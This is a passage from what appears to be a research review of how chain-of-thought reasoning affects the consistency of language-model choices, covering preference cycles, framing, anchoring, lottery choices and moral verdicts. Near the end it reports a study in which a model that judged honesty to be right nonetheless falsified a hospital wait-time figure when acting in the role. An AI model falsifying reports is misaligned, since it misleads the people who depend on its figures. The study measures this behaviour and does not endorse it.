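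Now suppose that the model reasons first and decides each pair on the criterion where the apartments differ most. It prefers B to A because of the commute, C to B because of the space, and A to C because of the rent. Its choices no longer depend on the order of the options, and it would give the same answers every time. The three choices form a cycle, although each explanation sounds sensible.

A model that considers all the criteria can still produce a cycle. If it picks the apartment that wins on more criteria, it prefers A to B (on rent and space), B to C (on rent and commute), and C to A (on commute and space), which is the earlier cycle in the opposite direction. Adding up the scores would avoid cycles, because each apartment's total would stay the same from one comparison to the next. So on this explanation, reasoning causes cycles only when it doesn't apply fixed weights to the criteria.

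Xu and colleagues' experiment with checklists partly tests this explanation. If changing criteria cause cycles, listing the criteria in advance should make cycles less common. The checklist slightly reduced the number of intransitive cases for direct answers, from 68 to 64, but increased it from 153 to 177 with reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's own criteria conflicted with the list. The increase is some evidence against changing criteria as the cause, but a checklist does not set the weight of each question, so the judge could still decide each pair on a different one. A more informative test would be to record which criterion decided each comparison and check whether cycles are more common when it changes.

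### Comparisons with one criterion

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions with one fixed criterion, such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten subjects, including building heights, city populations and the heat of peppers, with 45 to 1,000 items in each. Every item went into two new pairs, for a total of about 14,700 pairs. The models answered 12 versions of each question, with three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the two items in both orders.

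The researchers also asked the models for each number separately, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres, to check how often a model's choice agreed with its own numbers. Without reasoning, models often contradicted their own numbers, and they would have been right more often if they had followed them. The order of the two items had a large effect. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the right answer was in the position it tended to choose.

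Lehmann and colleagues then compared the 1.7B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using the same weights in both conditions. Thinking raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points on average and agreement with the models' own numbers by almost the same amount. With thinking on, 1.1% to 1.6% of answers were unusable, compared with at most 0.6% with it off, but this difference is too small to explain the gains.

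The study did not count cycles. A model that took every answer from one fixed list of numbers could not produce a cycle, so closer agreement with such a list should mean fewer cycles. But agreement stayed well short of 100%. In many of the chains of thought the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before retrieving any numbers. In others, it retrieved different numbers from those it gave when asked directly. A model that recalls a different length for the same river in each comparison can still produce a cycle, even if length is its only criterion.

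The measure may also understate the benefit of thinking. The models gave the numbers with thinking off, so a model that recalled a better figure while thinking and chose based on it could count as inconsistent. The prompts also asked for only a name, and the system prompt asked for short answers. Some chains of thought contained no reasoning.

These results contrast with Liu and colleagues' results on story events, where the questions had right answers but reasoning lowered both accuracy and transitivity. One likely reason is that Qwen3's developers trained it to reason, while Liu and colleagues prompted ordinary chat models to reason. The lottery studies differed in the same way, and there too the models trained to reason did better.

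### One ranking or several

As described earlier, Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain models' intransitive choices. Their test used strong stochastic transitivity. They put each set of three items in order of their average win rates, then measured how far the model's choices fell short of the strong condition:

$$\max\bigl(\max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\bigr).$$

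They then compared the average shortfall with the amount that noise alone would produce.

Their conclusion depends on the noise being the same for every item. Suppose a model's average values for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. If the noise is normally distributed, the model chooses A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has a single ranking.

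Uneven noise of this kind cannot cause violations of the weak condition, but at least one of Chawla and colleagues' examples violates it. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several transitive rankings, much like the person in Regenwetter and colleagues' argument. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings, which in most cases predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The extra rankings did not always reflect different values. For example, when a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 compared the populations of 50 US cities, its main ranking put Denver 41st, but two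 others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, put it third.

At least some of these models reasoned before choosing. For thinking models, the researchers took the answer that came after the reasoning. They do not list the thinking models, but computing time suggests which models reasoned at length. Qwen 3.6 35B used 178 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), DeepSeek-R1 used 44 and GPT-OSS used about 22. The other four models used between 0.9 and 3.1 each. These four included the Think version of OLMo 3, which probably wrote little reasoning despite its name.

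All three slow models violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would explain, so reasoning evidently did not give them a single stable ranking. Whether reasoning reduced the violations is unclear. On moral dilemmas, the excess shortfall was 0.026 to 0.086 for the slow models and 0.033 to 0.092 for the fast ones. The two groups also overlapped on jokes and city populations. On the half-lives of isotopes, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 did better than all four fast models, with excesses of 0.019 and 0.021 compared with 0.031 to 0.077. This would fit the idea that reasoning helps more with facts than with values, but the models are unrelated and also differ in size, age and training.

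Chawla and colleagues suggest testing the theory of several rankings by analysing the topics in the chains of thought. If the theory is right, the reasons a model gives should change along with the ranking it appears to be using.

### Few cycles without written reasoning

Large models can have highly transitive preferences when they answer directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

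The researchers in these experiments showed pairs of outcomes in both orders and combined the results. The standard prompt asks which outcome the model would prefer and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B", so their main evidence for coherent preferences comes from answers without written reasoning. This suggests that a capable model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to have transitive preferences, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would make them more or less transitive.

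The rate of cycles is low partly because many of the comparisons are easy. Almost any ranking would put a kayak above an asteroid strike, for example. Larger models were also more decisive, which can reduce cycles by itself.

This also makes the result easier to reconcile with the findings of Chawla and colleagues, who used 50 items of one kind at a time, such as 50 jokes, where close calls are more common. A single utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if the remaining errors follow a pattern that one ranking cannot explain. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model also estimates noise separately for each outcome, so it can fit some violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues' test would count against a single ranking.

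A useful test would be to repeat the experiment on the same model weights with thinking mode on and off. As with the budget tests, the largest models have little room to improve, so any benefit would be easier to detect in smaller models or when the outcomes being compared are similar in value.

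## Framing, anchoring and irrelevant wording

Another way to test consistency is to ask a model two versions of a question that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and measure how much its choice changes. The detail might be the order of the options, a number mentioned in passing, or whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. Two studies from 2026 used this method to compare models with and without reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. In one, such changes had almost no effect on reasoning models choosing between lotteries. In the other, reasoning did not reliably reduce any of six biases in managerial decisions.

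### A frame and an anchor

The best-known framing effect involves a question about a disease that threatens 600 people. One response saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A second version of the question describes the first response as letting 400 people die for certain. The facts are the same, but people tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

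Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models this problem and three similar ones, each in both wordings. The models answered directly with one letter. The table shows how often they chose the certain outcome.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
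| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking off) | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% |

Direct answers can therefore depend heavily on the frame. When the models could first read four cards with more information about the options, the gap shrank in five of the six models and grew slightly in the other, GPT-4o mini. But most of the cards gave reasons to prefer the certain outcome, so the smaller gaps aren't evidence that more information makes a model less sensitive to wording. The study did not test reasoning.

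An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media. The model chooses from eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The second version begins by asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the model then chooses a higher percentage than in the first version, the anchor has influenced it. However, the 87% may not be entirely irrelevant, since a reader might take it as a hint about what is normal.

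A model may also have read about famous experiments in training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is trained to reason, with prompts that named the framing experiment. The model chose the certain outcome 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. The gap grew from 62 to 79 points in a newly invented scenario unrelated to medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised answer. It may still have learned how people are supposed to behave in such experiments and acted accordingly. The comparison used one scenario of each kind.

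### Reasoning models choosing between lotteries

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) wrote new lotteries resembling the classic ones for *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and gave three pairs of them to 20 models and 360 people in the United States.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
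| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The options appeared in both orders and under three instructions about explaining the choice. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others showed lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times at a temperature of 1.

Let $p(x)$ be the share of answers that choose option A in situation $x$, and let $S(x)$ be the set of versions of that situation that differ only in the order of the options. Order consistency is then

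$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Bigl(\max_{x' \in S(x)} p(x') - \min_{x' \in S(x)} p(x')\Bigr),$$

where $X$ is the set of all situations. A model that chooses A 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second scores 0.5 on that pair. Prompt consistency uses the same formula, except that the versions in $S(x)$ differ in the instruction about explanations. Frame consistency compares the gain and loss versions:

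$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\bigl|\,p(\text{gain}) - (1 - p(\text{loss}))\,\bigr|.$$

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly unaffected by the order of the options and hardly affected by the frame or the instruction. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly sensitive to all three. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people.

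The result for order is the clearest, because the order of two lotteries is irrelevant to which one is better. It differs from the pattern in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where prompting small chat models to explain themselves mostly increased their position bias.

The result for frames is harder to interpret because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Frame consistency is high when a model reverses its choice between the two versions, as it would if it maximised expected payoff. In the second pair, a model that maximises expected payoff takes the gamble when the amounts are gains and the certain amount when they are losses, so it scores 1. A cautious model that takes the certain amount both times scores 0, although its choices don't contradict each other.

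Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles to avoid the certain loss also scores 1. This is the usual human pattern, and it may help explain why people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. Another reason is that they pooled all the participants. Disagreement between people could bring $p$ close to one half, and a $p$ that is always one half also gives a score of 1. The low scores of conversational models may therefore partly reflect a steady attitude to risk.

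None of these is a same-weights comparison, but some of the models are siblings. For the siblings, Ge and colleagues estimated a parameter $\beta$, which plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the portfolio study. When $\beta$ is near zero, the model chooses almost at random. They estimated it separately for gains and losses and allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000. The table gives the estimates for questions that stated the probabilities, with the conversational sibling before the reasoning one.

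| Family | $\beta$ for gains | $\beta$ for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

Many estimates are at the limits of the allowed range, so their exact sizes are not very informative, but the reasoning model was more decisive in every family. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

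The Olmo models suggest that reasoning training may not be the whole explanation. Their developers built the Instruct version by further training an early Think version as a chat model. The early Think version already chose like the other reasoning models, but the Instruct version did not, even though it had received at least some of the reasoning training. It may have chosen differently because it lacked the habit of reasoning before answering, but the further training could also have changed its choices in other ways.

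Ge and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens and left out replies without a valid choice, which could have affected the reasoning models' scores. If the limit included hidden reasoning, these rules would have removed the replies with the longest chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 1,024 reasoning tokens in Kraishan's experiment.

### Asking for an explanation

The three instructions asked for only "A" or "B", for a choice "plus one brief sentence for explanation", or for a choice plus a brief mathematical explanation. Most models came closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to add a sentence. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often moved them back. But both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved like a conversational model, away from maximising expected payoff.

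Reasoning models were steadier. The instruction made little difference to four of the seven: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think and the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. Qwen3 30B Thinking and the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think changed only when asked for mathematics.

Both instructions ask for the choice first and the explanation second. If a conversational model obeys, it writes "A" or "B" before it starts to explain, so the explanation cannot change its choice. Any change in its choices must then come from the wording of the instruction, and would not be evidence that a little reasoning helps and more of it hurts. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

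The order also matters for their suggestion that asking for mathematics may only make conversational models wordier. Extra words could worsen a choice only if the model wrote them before choosing. Some models may have ignored the requested order and calculated first, in which case the results mix two effects. The results are better evidence that conversational models are sensitive to irrelevant wording than evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning.

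### Six biases in managerial decisions

Kraishan took 30 short decision scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a treatment version, which added an anchor, a frame or some other feature that should not affect the decision. Seven models answered each version ten times at a temperature of 1. The whole experiment took 12,350 calls. As described earlier, the comparison held the weights fixed only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

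The models answered by choosing a numbered option. If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average option numbers in the control and treatment versions, and there are $n$ options, the bias score is

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction found in people. If a model's average answer to the budget question rose from 50% to 70% after the question about 87%, it would have moved two options out of a possible ten and would score 0.2.

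Kraishan mainly compared the size of the score, $|s|$, which ignores direction. Reasoning models had slightly larger scores than their comparators in all four families. The difference was 0.056 for GPT-5.1, 0.026 for DeepSeek and 0.015 for Qwen, and it averaged 0.031 over all four families. This average difference is not statistically significant (p = .157, 95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models more biased. It is evidence against a large reduction in bias, though, because the interval includes reductions of at most 0.010, and the comparators' average scores were around 0.25.

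Random variation increases the size of the score, $|s|$, even when a model has no bias. If an unbiased model's answers varied with a standard deviation of one option on an eleven-option scale, its average $|s|$ would still be about 0.036 with ten answers to each version. Reasoning could therefore raise the score without adding any bias if it made answers more variable from one try to the next. That might account for some of the 0.031.

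More reasoning did not reliably help either. Kraishan estimated how the score changed with each doubling of the reasoning tokens a model actually produced, and found no reliable decrease in any model. The score rose slightly for GPT-5.1, by about 0.008 per doubling, but this model produced nearly the same amount of reasoning whenever reasoning was on, so the trend is effectively another comparison of reasoning on and off. Claude provides a better test because its average reasoning per scenario ranged from zero to about 800 tokens. Its score barely changed over that range.

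The comparison may also understate the effect of reasoning, because models with thinking off could still reason in their visible replies. Malberg and colleagues' original procedure encouraged this by letting models reason freely before choosing.

### The direction of the biases

Kraishan also averaged the signed scores over all models and settings.

| Bias | Usual pattern in people | Mean score | 95% interval |
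|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number mentioned earlier | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Describing outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment becomes a reason to continue | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
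| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

In every model, anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, while framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation went in the opposite direction. Only the results for anchoring and framing are reliable under a test suited to just five scenarios per bias, with a correction for testing six biases.

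A reversed framing effect is surprising because Malberg and colleagues found human-like biases with the same benchmark, and Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing effects in the same direction as in humans. Kraishan suggests several possible reasons, including newer models, the small number of scenarios and the averaging of ten answers.

The formulas suggest another possibility. Malberg and colleagues' score for a control answer $a_C$ and a treatment answer $a_T$ is

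$$m = k\,\frac{|a_C - y_C| - |a_T - y_T|}{\max\bigl(|a_C - y_C|,\ |a_T - y_T|\bigr)},$$

where $y_C$ and $y_T$ are reference values. When both reference values are zero, the numerator is $k(a_C - a_T)$, whereas Kraishan's is $k(\mu_T - \mu_C)$. With the same $k$, the two scores have opposite signs. Now suppose instead that both reference values equal an anchor that is higher than both answers. The numerator becomes $k(a_T - a_C)$, and the signs agree. So if Kraishan used the benchmark's values of $k$ unchanged, anchoring could keep its sign while other biases were reversed, which is close to the pattern in the table.

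Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the analysis may already correct for this. The published code should show whether it does. Until someone checks, the reversals are less certain than the finding about reasoning, which relies on $|s|$ and so is unaffected by the sign of $k$.

### Anchoring and restating the number

In a third version of the anchoring scenarios, the prompt included an instruction to restate every number in it before answering. This lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average. Kraishan presents it as an easy fix worth testing, since no amount of reasoning had reduced anchoring. But the reduction is less than a tenth of the average anchoring score and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .057), and two of the seven models did not improve. The restatement could also be considered a very short chain of thought,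 since the model writes it before answering.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) report somewhat better results for reasoning in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They asked 11 models 100 questions, most of them factual. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords) and then gave its own estimate. In the other 40, the prompt mentioned an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine, before asking for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican.

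For the higher-or-lower questions, the strength of the anchor was

$$\left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|,$$

which compares the model's median answers after a high and a low anchor. A value of 0.5 means that the answers moved half as far as the anchors did. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if this value was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar rule for unrelated numbers.

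The two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, 22% for Qwen3 235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o followed at 27%, and the other models ranged from 35% to 61%. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the models are unrelated and the two reasoning models were also among the largest.

In the same study, Huang and colleagues also ran a test with fixed weights, telling two small chat models to state a standard for judging the question before answering it.

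| Model | All questions | Higher-or-lower questions | Unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% → 24.7% | 38.3% → 19.0% | 29.0% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% → 40.8% | 43.3% → 34.5% | 35.0% → 50.0% |

The figures are shares of anchored questions, first without this instruction and then with it. The instruction reduced anchoring when the number was part of the question but increased it when the number was unrelated, possibly because reasoning about an unrelated number can lead a model to use it. Simply telling the models to think carefully did not help either model overall.

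DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought also mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the model was anchored. This does not necessarily conflict with Kraishan's finding that restating the anchor helps slightly. A model may mention the number because it is relying on it, which is different from repeating it on instruction.

### Reconciling the two studies

Ge and colleagues and Kraishan both tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of models can't explain why they reached different conclusions. The difference between sibling and same-weights comparisons also explains little, because Kraishan used both kinds and found no benefit in either. The same-weights results for Claude and GPT-5.1 are the better evidence about reasoning itself. Ge and colleagues had no same-weights comparison, so some of the large differences they found may come from training rather than reasoning.

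The difference between the questions is a more likely explanation. A model can make every choice between Ge and colleagues' lotteries by multiplying probabilities and payoffs, which gives the same answer whichever option comes first. No calculation determines what share of a budget should go to social media. A model that reasons about it may consider the same things it would have without the anchor and still choose a number near 87%. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning makes choices between lotteries more consistent by leading models to apply a formula.

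The lists of past payoffs, from which the model has to estimate the probabilities, offer some further support. With these lists, the leading reasoning models moved moderately away from maximising expected payoff, and most reasoning models with public weights moved far from it. This is not necessarily a mistake, since 20 payoffs drawn from a lottery can have a different average from the lottery.

The word "framing" also means different things in the two studies. Ge and colleagues turned gains into losses, which changes the outcomes, while Kraishan's scenarios describe the same facts in two ways. A model could correctly reverse its choice when gains become losses and still choose differently when "200 saved" is reworded as "400 die". In the disease problem, both options save 200 people on average, so calculating the expected value doesn't settle the choice.

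The same result can lead to different conclusions depending on whether framing scores are signed or unsigned. Suppose reasoning changes a model's framing score from 0.1 to −0.3. A researcher who counts only shifts in the human direction would conclude that reasoning removed the bias, while one who measures the size of the shift would conclude that the bias tripled. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with human biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that test resisted framing better than others but showed no similar gain on the remaining biases. Kraishan points out that such a result is compatible with a reversed framing effect.

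Averaging signed scores can hide a bias. A model that scored 0.3 on one scenario and −0.3 on another would average zero, although the wording affected it both times. It seems best to report both signed and absolute scores for each bias.

Neither study covers many situations. Kraishan's 12,350 calls give precise answers about 30 scenarios, but only five of them concern any one bias. Even if a change helps in all five, a test that looks only at direction gives

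$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625,$$

which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Reasoning could therefore reduce one bias moderately without this experiment detecting it. The overall comparison uses all 30 scenarios and is more convincing, but a benefit for one bias could cancel out harm for another. Ge and colleagues' results rest on only three pairs of lotteries, although they checked that changing the opening words of the prompt did not remove the gap between the two groups of models.

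The most useful next step would be to test one model on both lottery choices and budget decisions, with its thinking mode on and off. If reasoning helps mainly by supplying a formula, it should make the lottery choices more consistent but leave the budget decisions about as easy to influence as before.

### The current size of framing effects

The most recent large test, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), examines the advice seven models give in 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each scenario, someone considers an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain version of the scenario states the chance of success, and the loss version states the chance of not succeeding. The models recommended for or against the action, or answered that they were uncertain.

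The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", so a test that counted only direct reversals would have missed almost the whole effect. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the prompt described the chance of success and advised against the action when it described the chance of failure.

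| Model | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their recommendations slightly more often than GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model. Qwen3-VL, which wrote out long reasoning, changed its recommendations least often. The models differ in more than reasoning, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that reasoning models can remain sensitive to framing. Several of the models were at least a generation old by the time of the study, and newer ones may do better.

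Random variation accounts for only a small part of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and collected three answers to each version. Answers to different versions disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for answers to the same version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendations changed in only 14.1% of cases in this follow-up, so a model's sensitivity to framing can depend on the scenarios and the style of the prompt.

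In the follow-up, stating both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Giving only one probability and telling the model to identify the other and consider both reduced the rate only to 22.8%, even though finding the missing number takes a single subtraction.

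## Moral verdicts and trade-offs between values

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and someone could stop it by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. A model can count the lives at stake, but it must also judge whether that count should decide the answer. If reasoning changes the model's verdict, no standard shows which verdict was better in the way that expected values usually do for a choice between two lotteries. The change may correct a mistake, reflect a reconsideration that could reasonably have gone the other way, or be due to chance.

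### Five models with thinking on and off

The most direct evidence comes from Madur's comparison of the same model weights with thinking off and on, in which thinking changed few verdicts. The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems, 25 questions about concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and 10 current controversies such as gene editing. The other 50 were ten pairs that each described one case in two ways and ten triplets that each varied who was involved. Each model answered three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. The last two columns of the table give counts out of ten, first with thinking off and then with it on.

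| Model | Verdicts changed | Ethical labels changed | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts | Triplets with differing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, because three answers are a small sample. Suppose a model approves of an action 60% of the time in both modes. The chance that most of its three answers approve is

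$$0.6^3 + 3(0.6)^2(0.4) = 0.648,$$

so the two modes give different majorities with probability $2 \times 0.648 \times 0.352 \approx 0.46$. Ten dilemmas like this would produce four or five changed verdicts even if thinking had no effect. They would also produce differing answers within one mode on about seven of the ten, and seven was the most that Madur found for any model in any mode. Chance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek and Qwen, which ran at temperature zero.

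In both modes, the prompt asked for the verdict first, then a confidence rating, one of six ethical labels, two or three sentences of reasoning and a general principle. The answers with thinking off therefore also contain written reasons, but the model wrote them after the verdict, so they could not affect it. The label also comes after the verdict, so a new label may mean only that the model explained the same verdict differently.

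Madur checked the labels by counting terms such as "greatest good" and "mere means" in the thinking text. The label matched the theory whose terms appeared most often in at least 90% of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, in 58% for GPT-5.5 and in 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is based on only 25 of 286 texts, because Claude rarely used any of the listed terms.

The paraphrase results had almost no room for improvement. With thinking, Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten matching pairs to nine, which is too small a change to show that thinking makes choices less consistent.

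Thinking mode seems to have helped more with the triplets. The number of triplets with differing verdicts fell in three models and rose in none. Madur calls thinking mode a defensible default where fairness matters. But across all five models, the total fell only from nine to five out of 50.

Some of the differing verdicts may also not have been faults. In one triplet, the person stealing food from a supermarket is an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. With thinking off, DeepSeek accepted the first two thefts and rejected the third. Many people would agree, since need is a reason to treat the cases differently. A model that gave all three the same verdict would score better on this measure without making better judgments.

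### Agreement between the models

Madur found that turning thinking on barely changed how much different models agreed, although agreement should rise if reasoning tends to lead towards one answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.78 across all scenarios with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

Madur then separated the 79 scenarios on which all five models agreed with thinking off from the 21 on which they did not. The footbridge scenario was among the 21 because only Gemini approved of pushing the stranger. On those 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. On the other 79, turning thinking on led a single model to dissent in four cases, a different model each time.

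The rise on disputed cases is suggestive at best. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36, and the rise (p = .026) would not remain significant after a correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

The way Madur selected the scenarios also favours a rise. The models disagreed on these 21 in one set of answers, so some of them would return to agreement in any second set, with or without thinking. Four scenarios moved from unanimity to a lone dissenter. If chance moved another four the opposite way, each would gain four agreeing pairs, and the average for the disputed set would rise by

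$$\frac{4 \times 4}{21} \approx 0.8,$$

which is more than half of the observed 1.3. A second run with thinking off would show how much of the rise belongs to thinking.

### Acting on one's own judgment

Reblitz-Richardson compared what a model does with what the same model judges to be right, which removes the need for a right answer. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the wait is under 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. In one conversation the model is asked what Dana should do, and in another it is told that it is Dana and must choose. OLMo-3 7B Instruct judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when it played Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 tries.

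Reblitz-Richardson selected scenarios in which OLMo-3's own actions showed some pull towards the violation. The model acted against its judgment in 19% of them, and in 10% when the incentive was removed. Part of the gap between judgment and action comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers, because the model reasoned in writing before it judged but acted by giving a single letter.

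The main test of reasoning used OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two models with a detectable gap. Before acting, each model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning about what was at stake. In the control condition, it instead wrote up to 512 tokens restating the situation in detail, without evaluating it. Like the filler text described earlier, this control matches the length of the reasoning, but it also makes the model review the facts. The table shows the change in the probability of the violating option, in percentage points.

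| Comparison | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning vs restatement | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Reasoning vs restatement cut off early | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| 64 tokens of reasoning vs restatement | +2.4 | −20.5 |
| Reasoning vs restatement, incentive removed | −5.2 | −20.8 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the +2.4. The 95% intervals for the main comparison are −11.7 to −3.7 for OLMo-3 and −39.5 to −30.7 for Llama. Reblitz-Richardson reports that OLMo-3 committed 72% as many violations after reasoning as after restating the situation, and Llama committed 30% as many. Those ratios imply that the violation rate fell from about 28% to 20% for OLMo-3 and from 50% to 15% for Llama.

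The sizes of the two models' effects can't be compared, because Llama finished reasoning within 512 tokens in 90% of replies and OLMo-3 in only 8%. The experiment therefore usually forced OLMo-3 to answer before it had finished reasoning. Interruption alone might change the choice, so Reblitz-Richardson also cut the restatement off early. This made OLMo-3 slightly more likely to choose the violation, so interruption does not explain the benefit of reasoning. In a small follow-up with 16 scenarios, OLMo-3 could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Its decision matched the forced one in 12 scenarios, and the other four did not all change in the same direction.

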